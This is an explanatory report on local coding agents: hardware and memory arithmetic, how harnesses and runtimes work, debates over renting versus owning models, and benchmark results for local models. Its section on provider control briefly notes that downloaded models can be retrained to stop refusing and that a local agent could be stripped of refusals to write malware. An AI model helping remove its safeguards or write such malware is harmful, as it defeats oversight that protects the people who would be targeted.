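# Coding Agents on Local Hardware: Dependence, Oversight and Reliability Without the Cloud

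## What a local coding agent is and what it needs to run

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop on a software project. It reads files, edits code, runs commands and reacts to the results until it finishes the task or something stops it. Most programmers who use one run the agent's program on their own computer but pay to use a model that runs in the data centre of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A local coding agent instead uses an open-weight model that runs on the user's own laptop or on a machine with a single graphics card. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters (the billions of numbers that make up the model) so that anyone can download and run them, subject to a licence.

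Whether a local coding agent brings privacy, lower bills or independence depends a good deal on where each request goes, how much memory the model needs, and how long each step takes.

### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a programmer types "the leap-year test fails, fix it" into a terminal. The program that receives this is the harness, which some writers call a scaffold. It sends the model a long text containing standing instructions, a description of every available tool (run a command, read a file, edit a file) and, near the end, the programmer's request. A developer who writes as rvernica measured this text by logging what a harness called OpenCode sent to a local model. For a request to list the files in a directory, the text was about 11,500 tokens long, where a token is a chunk of text the size of a short word or less. Tool descriptions made up 70% of the text, and the user's request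 made up 0.1%.

The model's reply is also just text, but it contains a tool call instead of an answer. A tool call is a structured request for the harness to do something, in this case to run the test suite with an exact command. The model cannot run anything itself. The harness parses the call, asks the programmer for approval if its settings require that, runs the command and captures the output, which shows one failure with a file name and line number. It adds this output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The model's next replies request, in turn, a read of the file, an edit to a faulty condition and another test run. Once the tests pass, the model produces a closing message without a tool call, which the harness treats as the signal to stop. The loop also ends if the programmer interrupts it or it reaches a cap on the number of steps.

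The loop stops when a reply arrives without a tool call, which doesn't guarantee that the bug is gone. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports complaints from early testers that one new local model often read the code and then finished without changing a file. The loop can also fail at the first step. When rvernica tried Qwen 2.5 Coder, a small model specialised for programming, it never produced a tool call that the software could parse, because its makers had trained it on a different format. The general-purpose version of the same model worked.

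### Model, runtime and harness

The model is a file of parameters that does nothing until a program called the runtime loads it into memory and uses it to compute replies. Common runtimes include Ollama, llama.cpp and vLLM. The harness is a separate program, and the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. The harness and runtime exchange messages, in most cases through an interface copied from OpenAI, so the parts are fairly easy to swap. In *Using Local Coding Agents*, Raschka ran the same Qwen model from Alibaba in Alibaba's own harness, Qwen Code, and then in Codex and Claude Code. Switching to Codex took one short configuration file.

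It is less clear how well a model works when moved from one harness to another. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) found that training on runs from one harness carried over only weakly to others. Raschka was surprised to get better results from his Qwen model in Codex than in the harness its makers had tuned it for, but he tried only five small tasks and warns against drawing strong conclusions from them.

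Distinguishing the model, the harness and the runtime helps when tracing a fault. For example, rvernica found that every line break in files the agent wrote had turned into a space. The runtime was occasionally splitting the code for a line break across two messages, while the model and the harness were working correctly.

A harness running in a local terminal is little evidence that the model is local too. By default, Claude Code and Codex edit files on the user's disk but send every request, including the contents of the files they have opened, to the provider. An agent that uses Ollama may also depend on a remote model, because Ollama sells access to models in its own cloud through the same commands. Raschka mentions GLM 5.2, an open-weight model too large for consumer hardware, as one that people can use "locally" in this way. The surest test is to disconnect the network and see whether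 the agent still works. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes how the company's researchers took a MacBook Pro on a flight and had the model build a playable flight simulator offline in a few minutes.

Raschka had a coding agent he already trusted audit the source code of Qwen Code. He reports that with a local model, prompts may stay on the machine, but the harness can still send session identifiers and tool-use data to Alibaba's servers until the user turns that off. He adds that Codex and Claude Code have similar defaults, and that Claude Code is the hardest of the three to check because Anthropic has not officially published its code.

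### Four arrangements

A provider runs a cloud model, and the user has only the harness. Cloud models include the frontier models (the most capable of their time, which their makers mostly keep closed) and any open-weight model that someone rents by the token.

With a local model, everything runs on the user's own laptop or single-GPU machine. Raschka's setup stretches this definition slightly. He runs his model on a DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer from Nvidia, and connects to it from a Mac through an encrypted tunnel, but he owns both machines and no provider sees the traffic.

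An on-premises model runs on an organisation's own servers and is usually much larger than a model that runs on a laptop. Mediasat's *Amazon releases Ergo, an AI model companies can run on their own* (2026) reports that Amazon released Ergo on 2 December with 1.1 trillion parameters, far too many for any laptop. Amazon also offers Ergo through its Bedrock cloud service, so some customers run the model on-premises and others use it in the cloud.

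Many people use both local and cloud models. Raschka still does most of his daily work with Codex and Claude Code on their makers' models and also keeps a local setup, and rvernica would hand larger refactors to a hosted model. A promise such as "the code never leaves the machine" then holds only for the requests that stay local, and the user has to know which requests those are.

### How much memory the weights take

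The parameters, or weights, must sit in memory while the model runs, and the sum is short:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish models with 16 bits per parameter. At that size, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB of memory, more than any ordinary graphics card holds. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, which can reduce quality. At 4 bits, the same model needs 13.5 GB.

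Actual 4-bit model files take up more than 4 bits per parameter. Meswani (2026), in *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local*, gives about 18 GB for Microsoft's 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, which works out to 5.3 bits per parameter. Quantized formats also store scaling factors for each group of weights, and they often keep sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer shrinks by a similar proportion, from over 55 GB to just under 20 GB, according to The Daily Jagran's *Meta Launches Muse Glimmer AI Model For Local Agent Workflows*.

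Weights can be compressed to fewer than four bits each. In November 2026, PrismML released a version of Qwen3.8-27B in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Three values need about 1.6 bits, so the formula gives 5.3 GB; IT之家's *约 1/9 体积保留 93.7% 编程能力* reports an actual size of 5.9 GB. By PrismML's own figures, this version keeps about 94% of the full model's score on one set of coding tasks. The company also concedes that compressed models tend to accumulate errors over long tasks, which is a worrying weakness for an agent.

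### The KV cache

Weights are a fixed cost. The second large item grows with the conversation. To produce each new token, a standard language model compares it with every earlier token, using two lists of numbers, a key and a value, that each layer of the model computes for each token. The runtime stores these in the KV cache so as not to compute them again at every step. For standard attention its size is:

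cache in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 stands for key and value. KV heads and head dimension together say how many numbers each layer keeps per token.

Applying the formula to all 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B overestimates the memory needed by a factor of four. Qwen's published configuration lists 64 layers, 4 KV heads, a head dimension of 256 and a context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once) of 262,144 tokens. But only 16 of the layers use standard attention. The other 48 keep a summary whose size stays fixed as the text grows. The model therefore stores 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 = 32,768 numbers per token, or 65,536 bytes at 16 bits each. A conversation of 65,536 tokens takes 4.3 GB, and the full window takes 17.2 GB. With standard attention in all 64 layers, the full window would need 69 GB, several times the size of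 the weights.

Hessling's measurement provides a check on the formula. He ran the older Qwen3.6-27B, for which Qwen lists the same layers and heads, from a 19 GB file with a 65,536-token window and an 8-bit cache. By the formula, the cache should take 2.1 GB, bringing the total to a little over 21 GB. He measured 22.1 GB in use, and the difference is about what would be expected for the runtime's working space.

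The same arithmetic explains Microsoft's hardware advice. Meswani says a 24 GB card can run Qwen3.8-27B with a window of up to 64,000 tokens, and a 32 GB card can run it with the full 262,000. With a 16-bit cache, the full window would not fit on the 32 GB card, since the weights take 18 GB and the cache takes 17.2 GB. Microsoft's software quantizes the cache, and at 8 bits the cache takes half the memory, which brings the total below 27 GB.

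### Why a 35-billion-parameter model can run like a small one

Mixture-of-experts models divide most of their parameters into blocks called experts. For each token, a small component in each layer selects a few experts to run. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model Raschka uses, has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token.

The 35-billion-parameter model is fast because producing a token requires moving only the active weights from memory to the processor. At 4 bits, its 3 billion active parameters take up only 1.5 GB, against 13.5 GB for a dense 27-billion-parameter model, which uses all its weights for every token. The model still needs room for all 35 billion parameters because the choice of experts changes from token to token and is made only partway through the computation. Fetching a missing expert from disk at that point would make the model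 slow. The download is therefore 22 GB, and Raschka saw up to 30 GB in use with long prompts.

Sagrista, in *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, considers a 16 GB graphics card with 32 to 64 GB of ordinary memory enough for this model. The weights alone exceed 16 GB, so the runtime has to keep some of them in ordinary memory, which is slower. This slows a mixture-of-experts model less than a dense one, because it reads only a small share of its weights for each token.

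Inkling 2 Mini has 26.4 billion parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active. It runs its middle layers three times for every token, so the runtime reads the equivalent of 5.4 billion parameters per token. The repetition takes extra time but no extra memory for weights.

### Two kinds of waiting

The runtime first processes the prompt, a step called prefill. It can process many tokens at once, and the speed depends mostly on raw computing power. The runtime then generates the reply one token at a time, which is called decoding. Decoding speed is usually limited by how fast memory can deliver the model's weights.

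On rvernica's laptop, whose graphics card has only 4 GB of memory, a 3-billion-parameter model processed prompts at about 447 tokens per second and generated text at about 36, which is comfortable to follow. But even after he removed the four longest tool descriptions, the opening prompt was 6,300 tokens long, so the first word took 14 seconds to appear. A typical step, with one tool call and a short remark after it, took 20 to 30 seconds.

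Prefill matters more for agents than for chat because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step. Raschka logged one Claude Code run that used about 578,000 input tokens and 4,500 output tokens over 25 turns. At the speeds of rvernica's laptop, processing all that input from scratch would take more than 21 minutes, and generating the output would take about two. Prefix caching avoids most of this work. Each request begins with the same text as the one before, so the runtime can keep the KV cache from the last step and process only the new text, as Microsoft's Foundry Local does. The saving disappears whenever the harness rewrites an early part of the conversation, for instance to shorten it.

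The maximum decoding speed is roughly the memory bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token. Thinking Machines Lab compares models at 614 GB per second with 16-bit weights, which limits a dense 27-billion-parameter model to 11 tokens per second and Inkling 2 Mini to 57. Halving the bits per weight doubles the maximum. In *Local LLM benchmarks on AMD Strix Halo*, slb350 got 14 to 15 tokens per second from a dense 12-billion-parameter model at 8 bits and expected a 4-bit version to run about twice as fast.

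Speculative decoding can exceed this ceiling. A small drafting model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so one reading of the weights can yield more than one token. This probably explains AMD's claim of up to 24.5 tokens per second for Qwen3.8-27B on a chip of the same Strix Halo family. slb350's result implies that the chip delivers around 175 GB per second, enough for about 13 tokens per second from a 4-bit model of that size without speculative decoding. The gap may also be partly because AMD's figure is a maximum.

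### From Qwen3-Coder-Next to Foundry Local

Qwen3-Coder-Next, released in February 2026, was an early open-weight model designed for coding agents and local use. It has 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. To train it, the Qwen Team took real bug fixes from GitHub and rebuilt each project in its broken state, with tests that distinguished the broken code from the fixed code. They also planted bugs in working code, bringing the total to about 800,000 tasks, and then trained the model using the results of running its own attempts. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes 40 GB, which fits in the memory of a well-equipped Mac but not on a single consumer graphics card.

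Smaller models closed that gap within months. In April the start-up Poolside released Laguna XS.2, which needs 24 GB of video memory or a Mac with 36 GB, according to Инк. Qwen3.6 followed in versions with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters. Sagrista had found earlier models of this size no use for anything very productive, but he then changed his mind. In July Poolside (2026) released a larger model, Laguna S 2.1, whose 118 billion parameters still fit on one DGX Spark. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August.

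Microsoft's release of 5 November combined a model, a runtime and a harness into something close to a product. It runs Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits on Foundry Local, with GitHub Copilot as the harness. Inkling 2 Mini followed on 20 November at about 20 GB, and its makers ask for a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory, according to *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. The latest model is Recursive's Flint 1.1, which has 39.8 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active, in a 24 GB file. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Code gratis e senza cloud* reports that Recursive concentrated its retraining on tool calls in the format a harness expects, the step at which rvernica's small model had failed.

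The machines in use range from old laptops to graphics cards that cost more than the rest of the computer. These are decoding speeds that users, makers and the press have reported:

| Machine | Model | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, 4 GB Nvidia T1200 | Qwen 2.5 3B, 4 bits | 36 | rvernica |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | Qwen3.8-27B | up to 24.5 | AMD |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | about 30 | Raschka |
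| Mac Mini | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | about 40 | Raschka |
| One Nvidia RTX 5090, 32 GB | Laguna XS.2 | about 45 | Инк |
| One AMD Radeon, 32 GB | Qwen3.8-27B | up to 51.8 | AMD |
| One Nvidia RTX 5090, 32 GB | Qwen3.6-27B, about 5 bits | 55 | Hessling |
| Two Nvidia RTX 3090s | Inkling 2 Mini | about 200 | Botmonster Tech |

The rows are not directly comparable because they differ in prompt length, quantization and the use of speculative decoding. None of them includes the wait for prefill. Raschka's threshold for agent work is 20 to 30 tokens per second, and every machine in the table reaches it. He says GPT-5.5 ran at about that speed for him in the cloud at its "high" reasoning setting.

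## Four views of what moving off the cloud changes

Speed alone no longer decides whether to leave the cloud. People who write about the choice disagree more about what the move would achieve. Some want a tool that no company can take back or reprice (the ownership view). Others think programmers should use the best model available and keep paying for access (the capability view). Critics of coding agents say the harm comes from handing over the work, wherever the model runs (the reliance view). Some AI companies argue that keeping models on their own servers is safer because the provider can still intervene (the upstream-control view). Many people hold more than one of these views.

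### Owning the tool

In September 2026, Hackaday's *Local LLMs Can Work Better Than Claude, At Least For Some* retold the story of Anurag Singh, who kept hitting the usage limits on his $20-a-month Anthropic plan. He couldn't justify a higher tier, so he tried a local model, Qwen2.5 Coder 14B, on the MacBook Air he already had. The model's weights take about 7 GB at 4 bits, and the laptop has 16 GB of memory. Singh runs the model inside his code editor as a "rubber duck", the programmers' term for something to explain a bug to until the mistake becomes obvious. It follows a large project less well than Claude does, but Singh keeps track of the project himself.

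Singh left a metered service and got more done, but his case tells us little about local agents. He wanted help finding his own mistakes and didn't ask the model to fix them on its own. The faulty tool calls that made rvernica's small Qwen model fail hardly matter to someone who only wants to talk through a bug. Hackaday also calls what Singh gained "independence", though he was escaping a usage limit.

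Buckenham, in *keep your models close*, makes a fuller case for ownership, though about language models in general. Buckenham's example is MacWhisper, an app that runs one of OpenAI's transcription models on the user's own Mac. The downloaded copy would still work if its maker went bust or changed its prices, and nobody else gets to keep the recordings. The owner of a local model can also retrain it for a new purpose without asking permission. Buckenham's case rests on a moral objection to companies renting back, by the month, models they built out of what everyone else wrote.

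Buckenham's other argument is about marginal cost, the cost of one more request. Buckenham would like to add a feature to the app Downpour for cutting people out of photographs, but will only do so if the model can run on the user's device, where each use wouldn't cost money. Similarly, a programmer running an agent locally can let it try a third approach or run the tests again for almost nothing.

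Raschka's reasons are closer to daily programming. A local setup has fixed costs that don't change when a provider changes its prices. It also stays the same until its owner changes it, whereas a provider's upgraded model can solve more problems but still break a workflow built around the old one. He would rather have a local model process his receipts than send them to OpenAI or Anthropic. He also thinks it's wise to be comfortable with open-weight models in case the paid services become more restrictive.

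StartupHakk's *Own Your AI Dev Stack* takes the most sweeping view and calls for AI to be infrastructure that people own instead of a subscription they rent. StartupHakk gives away its local coding agent and sells installation and support for private deployments, so it has a financial interest in this view.

### Renting the best model

David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, admires the engineering that lets models run at home but thinks most developers should ignore it (*Local LLMs are how nerds now justify a big computer*, 2025). He believes every local model is so far behind the rented ones that anyone who tries both will soon return to renting. As an experiment, he switched from his $2,000 desktop to a $500 mini PC and barely noticed the difference.

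Hansson argues from quality and doesn't mention wages. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, comes closer to arguing from the price of a programmer's time. He runs a small software company and has seen people use coding agents to clone two of its products. He asks whether working with anything less than the best you can afford in such a market puts your livelihood at risk. He finds $200 a month for a top coding plan tolerable for what it produces.

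Ellis gives the median salary at Uber as $330,000. Over 2,000 working hours a year that is $165 an hour, so a $200 monthly plan pays for itself if it saves its user a little over 70 minutes a month compared with a free local model. At half that salary, it has to save about two and a half hours. These are small savings, which explains why people who find the frontier models even slightly better tend not to worry about the price.

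For anyone who pays by the token, the time a tool must save to justify its cost rises quickly. Uber caps spending at $1,500 a month per developer for each tool, according to Ellis, so a developer who reached the cap on two tools would have to save 18 hours a month. Ellis thinks providers are subsidising the flat-rate plans, and he sees serious value in open-weight or local models for heavy automated use. He bought an expensive graphics card for such work and is happy with it, though he still won't trust the model he runs on it to work unsupervised.

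Setup time also counts against local models. In *Viability of local models for coding*, Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, asked how well local agents serve developers who don't want to study specifications and adjust settings. She tried them on and off for about four weeks, found the experience frustrating, and concluded that they weren't ready for people who want something that simply works. Couch (2025), writing from the supplier's side in *Local models are not there (yet)*, similarly recommends against connecting the coding assistants he discusses to a local model, though this is possible.

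Hansson and Couch wrote in late 2025, before the release of Qwen3-Coder-Next and the later local models covered in the previous section, so their judgments of quality may be out of date. Böckeler's judgment deserves more weight because it dates from July 2026 and covers Qwen3.6, although Qwen3.8 and Inkling 2 Mini have come out since.

Better local models wouldn't remove every reason to rent. In *The case against local LLMs*, Haldar compares a language model to an airliner's jet engines, which are essential but only a small part of what the airline sells. Haldar argues that a company building apps should rent the model like any other utility and put its effort into the part customers notice. That argument is about models inside apps, so extending it to a programmer's coding agent is an inference. Ball, who helps build a coding agent called Amp, has gone furthest in this direction. In *Joy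 & Curiosity #95*, he says he now does all his development on remote machines and that using his own computer for it has started to feel unclean.

### The habit of delegating

In *Agentic Coding is a Trap*, Faye (2026) describes a paradox. An agent needs a supervisor who can think critically about code and debug it, but relying fully on the agent erodes those abilities. He also complains about vendor lock-in and unpredictable token bills. A local model would ease both problems but leave the paradox unchanged.

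Faye recommends regular periods without the tools. mpt.solutions' *Agentic Coding Isn't the Trap. Supervising From Your Head Is* (2026) first took him to be telling people to type their code by hand, then printed his correction. The two still disagree about the remedy. Faye focuses on how much the programmer delegates, while mpt.solutions wants supervision to depend less on anyone's memory and more on tests, automatic checks and a written log of past mistakes.

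*Skill Atrophy*, by Osmani, compares programmers to pilots whose manual flying deteriorates because the autopilot does most of it. Programmers discover the loss when the AI is unavailable and they are slower and less confident than before. Osmani wants people to keep using the tools, but thoughtfully. A local model works on a plane and during a provider's outage, so its owner might have fewer chances to notice the loss, though Osmani doesn't draw this conclusion.

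Boykis (2026) writes in *We should be more tired than the model* that after a session with an agent she has the code but hasn't done the thinking that normally goes with writing it. She compares the experience to pulling the lever on a slot machine and getting a solution. To put effort back in, she writes the first version herself and has the agent review it, or spends 20 minutes on a problem before opening the agent. She admits that these habits cancel the short-term gain in speed.

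Faye, Osmani and Boykis write about coding agents in general. It seems safe to infer that they would say the same of local ones, because the effects they describe are on the user and don't depend on where the computation takes place.

Glyph (2026), in *but what about video games?*, does apply the point to local models. People kept asking Glyph whether coding with a local model was any worse than playing a game on the same graphics card. Glyph answers that it is, mostly because of energy use, but also lists problems that remain when the model runs at home, including de-skilling, a cultivated dependency, and comprehension debt, the growing stock of code that nobody on a project understands. Glyph leaves the argument for these to another post, so this one does little more than assert that they persist.

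Glyph also concedes that people who run their own models can build interfaces that encourage addiction and dependency less than the big companies' harnesses do. This complicates the reliance view, because if the design of the harness causes part of the harm, moving off the cloud could reduce it. The user would have to change the harness too, though, and running Claude Code with a local model does not do that.

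### Control that stays with the provider

When a model runs in a company's data centre, the company receives every request, so it can look for signs of misuse and close accounts. If the model has a dangerous fault, the company can correct the fault for all users at once or switch the model off. None of this works on weights that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't delete the old copies or make anyone upgrade. Users can also train a downloaded model further until it stops refusing requests that its makers meant it to refuse.

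The holders of this view include companies that keep their weights closed. Buckenham, who opposes the view, reports without naming the companies that they sometimes cite safety when asked why they do so. Buckenham thinks the main reason is money, since a company that hopes to become a monopoly doesn't want rivals to study its model. But an argument can be correct even when a company has a selfish motive for making it, and Buckenham accepts much of this one. People can retrain a downloaded image model to produce deepfake pornography or images of child abuse, and can get a downloaded language model to explain how to build a bomb. Buckenham doesn't believe, however, that an AI might take over the world.

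None of these examples involves programming, so applying the argument to coding agents is again an inference, though a small one. Somebody could remove a local agent's refusals and have it write malware, and no provider would be able to notice.

Raschka says Anthropic recently throttled its flagship model when people used it for research on language models. He sees this as a reason to keep a local alternative, though a defender of upstream control would see a provider restricting use in a way that only a provider can.

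### Which views go together

Ownership and capability conflict less in practice than in theory. Ellis, like Raschka, does most of his work with rented models and also runs a local one. Böckeler, despite her complaints, now uses a local model. Glyph suspects that most people use frontier models and justify this by telling themselves they could always switch to local ones. That may well be true of many people, but Glyph also claims that nobody uses local models for much of anything, which is too strong given what Singh and Böckeler do.

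Valuing ownership is also compatible with worrying about reliance. Less than three weeks after describing her loss of control, Boykis wrote enthusiastically about agentic coding on her own Mac in *Running local models is good now* (2026).

The more capable a model is, the more its user is tempted to delegate to it and so rely on it. Ball doesn't review every line his agents write. He checks samples and the overall architecture, and asks the agent for "irrefutable proof" that something works. Boykis could use the same models and delegate less, but she would give up some of the speed that makes them worth renting.

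Ownership and upstream control are the hardest views to reconcile, because both rest on the fact that nobody else can change or withdraw a model once you have it. A partial compromise would be to release small coding models freely and keep the most capable ones on providers' servers, but this gets harder to maintain as small models improve. Better local models would weaken the capability argument for the cloud, but they would also strengthen the argument for upstream control, because people could download more capable models to misuse.

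### Where they part

Six questions divide the holders of these views, and evidence can bear on all of them.

- How often does a local agent complete a task that someone sets it? Hansson and Böckeler see a wide gap, while Suiche, in *Local Models Within Reach*, thinks local models are already the better answer for many uses of agents. Georgi Gerganov, who created the llama.cpp runtime, puts most of the trouble down to the harness and the way software formats prompts, in a comment quoted by Willison (2026). If he is right, some of the gap could close without any better models.
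- Can anyone leave a local agent alone for hours? Free tokens are worth most in long unattended runs, and those are the runs for which Ellis doesn't trust his.
- Is it cheaper? Singh already owned his laptop. For someone who has to buy the hardware, Hackaday warns that it may never pay for itself, and Koetsier, in *Can Apple's New Mac Ultra Replace Your $200/Month AI Coding Bill?*, thinks the gap in performance matters more than the date at which a Mac breaks even.
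- How much independence does the user get? Buckenham's downloaded model isn't going anywhere, but Buckenham also concedes that its successor will appear only if a large company finds it useful to give one away. Glyph expects users to need a newly trained model every few months.
- Who notices when the agent does something wrong, and who can stop it? Faye relies on a skilled programmer and mpt.solutions on tests and automatic checks. Defenders of upstream control want a provider watching as well, which a local user doesn't have.
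- Do programmers keep more of their skill with a local model? The reliance view implies that they don't, so long as they delegate as much as before. Singh delegates less, perhaps because his model can't do more, and it is an open question whether he would carry on that way with a better one.

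## How well local agents complete set coding tasks

The best local models now complete most clearly specified tasks of moderate difficulty, but they fail at harder ones that a frontier model can sometimes do. The main evidence is two experiments published in 2026, one on survey data and one on firmware. Neither tested the newest models, so any figure for the current gap between local and frontier models is an indirect estimate.

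### Preparing survey data

Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, had agents turn raw survey answers into variables ready for analysis, for instance by building one ethnicity variable from the first valid answer each person gave over the years. Researchers often can't give this work to a cloud model, because data agreements typically forbid sending personal records to outside services. The data came from Next Steps, a survey that has followed a group of young people in England from age 14 to 32.

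The test had 20 tasks covering 102 variables. For each task, the agent received detailed instructions and a description of the raw files. It then wrote a script in the statistical language R, ran it and fixed errors until it had a dataset. Eight open-weight models attempted every task three times. Nixon and colleagues compared the results cell by cell with a dataset that experienced researchers had prepared. A categorical variable passed if at least 95% of its cells matched, and a numerical variable had to match almost exactly. A task counted as complete only if all its variables passed.

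| Model | Tasks completed, full instructions | Tasks completed, short instructions | Full instructions, ignoring missing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.0% | 48.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73.3% | 50.0% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 61.7% | 43.3% | 88.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 60.0% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.3% | 40.0% | 66.7% |
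| Ministral 3 14B | 38.3% | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | no valid output | no valid output | no valid output |

Google's Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 45 of its 60 attempts and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 44 of 60, but they failed on different tasks. Qwen never completed the variables for participants' own economic activity, which Gemma got right every time. It did complete the variables for participants' education twice, a task Gemma never completed.

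Gemma 4 E4B, the smallest model, produced nothing valid. Nixon and colleagues attribute this to its failure to follow the harness's required response format rather than to its coding ability.

All seven working models got language and region right in every attempt. All 21 attempts at housing tenure failed, even though the instructions explained how to derive it. The categories for housing tenure are specific to the survey, whereas a measure such as body mass index has a standard definition that will have appeared many times in the models' training data. Completion rates were also lower for tasks with longer prompts, which were longer mostly because they included more documentation about the raw data.

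The researchers' scripts are public on GitHub, so some models may have seen the answers in training, though any such exposure didn't help them with housing tenure.

Nixon and colleagues estimate that quantized versions of the two leading models are suitable for a single 24 GB graphics card, and that a quantized GPT-OSS-20B is suitable for a mainstream card with 8 to 16 GB. The paper credits a computing facility at University College London and doesn't give the precision at which the models ran, so a 4-bit copy on a home machine might do somewhat worse than the tested models.

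### Shorter instructions and silent errors

Gemma's completion rate fell from 75.0% to 48.3% with the short instructions, which gave only the variables and the answer categories. Nixon and colleagues suggest that the lower scores came from differences in how the agents coded missing data. For example, the reference dataset uses different codes for refusals and for questions that didn't apply, and an agent can't know those codes unless it is given them.

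However, missing data can't explain most of the drop in completed tasks. When Nixon and colleagues left missing values out of the comparison, Gemma completed 86.7% of tasks with full instructions and 58.3% with short ones, a gap of 28 points compared with 27 before. The full instructions must therefore have specified other choices that the agent would otherwise have made differently from the researchers.

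Errors in missing values can also distort results. Ministral 3 14B, the weakest of the working models, coded a group of missing incomes as 1 instead of −1, which made them look like genuine answers. When Nixon and colleagues ran some simple regressions on its data, the estimated difference in income at 32 between White and Black African participants rose from £54 to £165. The coefficient for having been in paid work at 19 changed sign, from −£39 to +£11. Ministral's scripts had run without warnings, and its variables looked normal.

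The same regressions, run on Gemma's data, matched the researchers' results exactly. But these regressions used only variables from five tasks that Gemma had completed in all three attempts, so they don't show how much harm its mistakes would do in the tasks it failed.

### Writing firmware with different kinds of feedback

Nixon and colleagues didn't test any hosted models, so their results can't show how much a programmer loses by switching from a hosted model to a local one. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) ran five local Qwen3.5 models and two hosted OpenAI models on the same tasks in the same harness. The agents wrote firmware, the software that runs on a device's own small processor. The five tasks ranged from keeping a tank's level between two limits to taking a filter through a timed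 sequence and recovering from disturbances. The processor and the equipment were both simulated.

The agent started from a plain-language description, and hidden tests decided whether its firmware worked. García-Carrasco and colleagues varied how much help it got before or after submitting. Each model attempted each task three times under each of four conditions, which makes 420 runs in total. These are the passes out of 15:

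| Model | One try, no testing tools | Own tests only | Told pass or fail, can resubmit | Told what failed, can resubmit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 (hosted) | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| gpt-5.4-mini (hosted) | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "own tests only" condition comes closest to leaving an agent alone with a task. The agent can build the firmware, run it and write its own checks, but must decide for itself when the work is ready. In this condition, gpt-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs, Qwen3.5-27B passed 9 and gpt-5.4-mini passed 8.

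Fifteen runs per model are too few to distinguish models this close. By the paper's calculation, a test of this size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 44 to 49 percentage points, and even gpt-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B are only 33 points apart. Over all four conditions, however, gpt-5.4 passed 56 of 60 runs and Qwen3.5-27B passed 38, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

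The comparison may understate what Qwen3.5-27B can do. All the local models ran at 4 bits on one RTX 4090, a 24 GB gaming card, with their "thinking" mode turned off, so they didn't write out their reasoning before replying. The hosted models used the settings their provider chose. On the other hand, the rules allowed one submission in this condition, but the paper reports an average of 1.5 hidden evaluations per run for Qwen3.5-27B and 1.1 for gpt-5.4-mini, so some of the local model's runs may have had an extra chance.

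Qwen3.5-27B also made more tool calls, averaging 109 per run when relying on its own tests, compared with 55 for gpt-5.4-mini and 36 for gpt-5.4.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model, was quicker but less reliable than the dense 27B model. Across all conditions, it made its first submission after an average of 12 minutes, against 18 for the 27B model, but passed only 26 of 60 runs. It passed 4 of 15 runs with only its own tests and 10 when it received detailed failure reports. García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that it can often repair a reported fault but struggles to build good checks of its own. A project that already has thorough tests might therefore benefit much more from this model than one that relies on the agent to write them.

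Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, used an average of 55 million tokens per run, over 13 times as many as the 27B model. It made a submission in only eight of its 60 runs, and none passed.

A better harness might reduce some of these weaknesses, as Gerganov's comment about local models implies. One common approach is to split the work among several agents with different roles. Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues (2026), in *ExecuGraph*, tested this with 4-bit Qwen2.5 models of 7 billion parameters, comparing a single attempt, repeated attempts with error messages, and a team of six agents that included a planner and a reviewer. On 30 short algorithm problems, they found no statistically significant difference between the three. With another model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, the six-agent team raised accuracy on one category of problem from 57.5% to 80.0%. They infer that stronger models benefit more,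 but one category is weak evidence for that, and neither result is much evidence of how agents would perform on a large project.

### What quantization does to an agent

In two controlled tests, quantizing a model to 4 bits had little effect on final scores but sometimes considerably changed how the agent reached them.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) compared four 16-bit models with their 4-bit copies on 115 competitive programming problems, with three attempts at each. The agent could run its code up to five times per problem. No model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy when quantized. But the largest, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fell from 48 solutions in 345 attempts to 37 with one quantization method and 38 with another, a drop of more than a fifth that narrowly missed significance in one analysis. All the models solved so few problems that the test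 could easily have missed a real loss.

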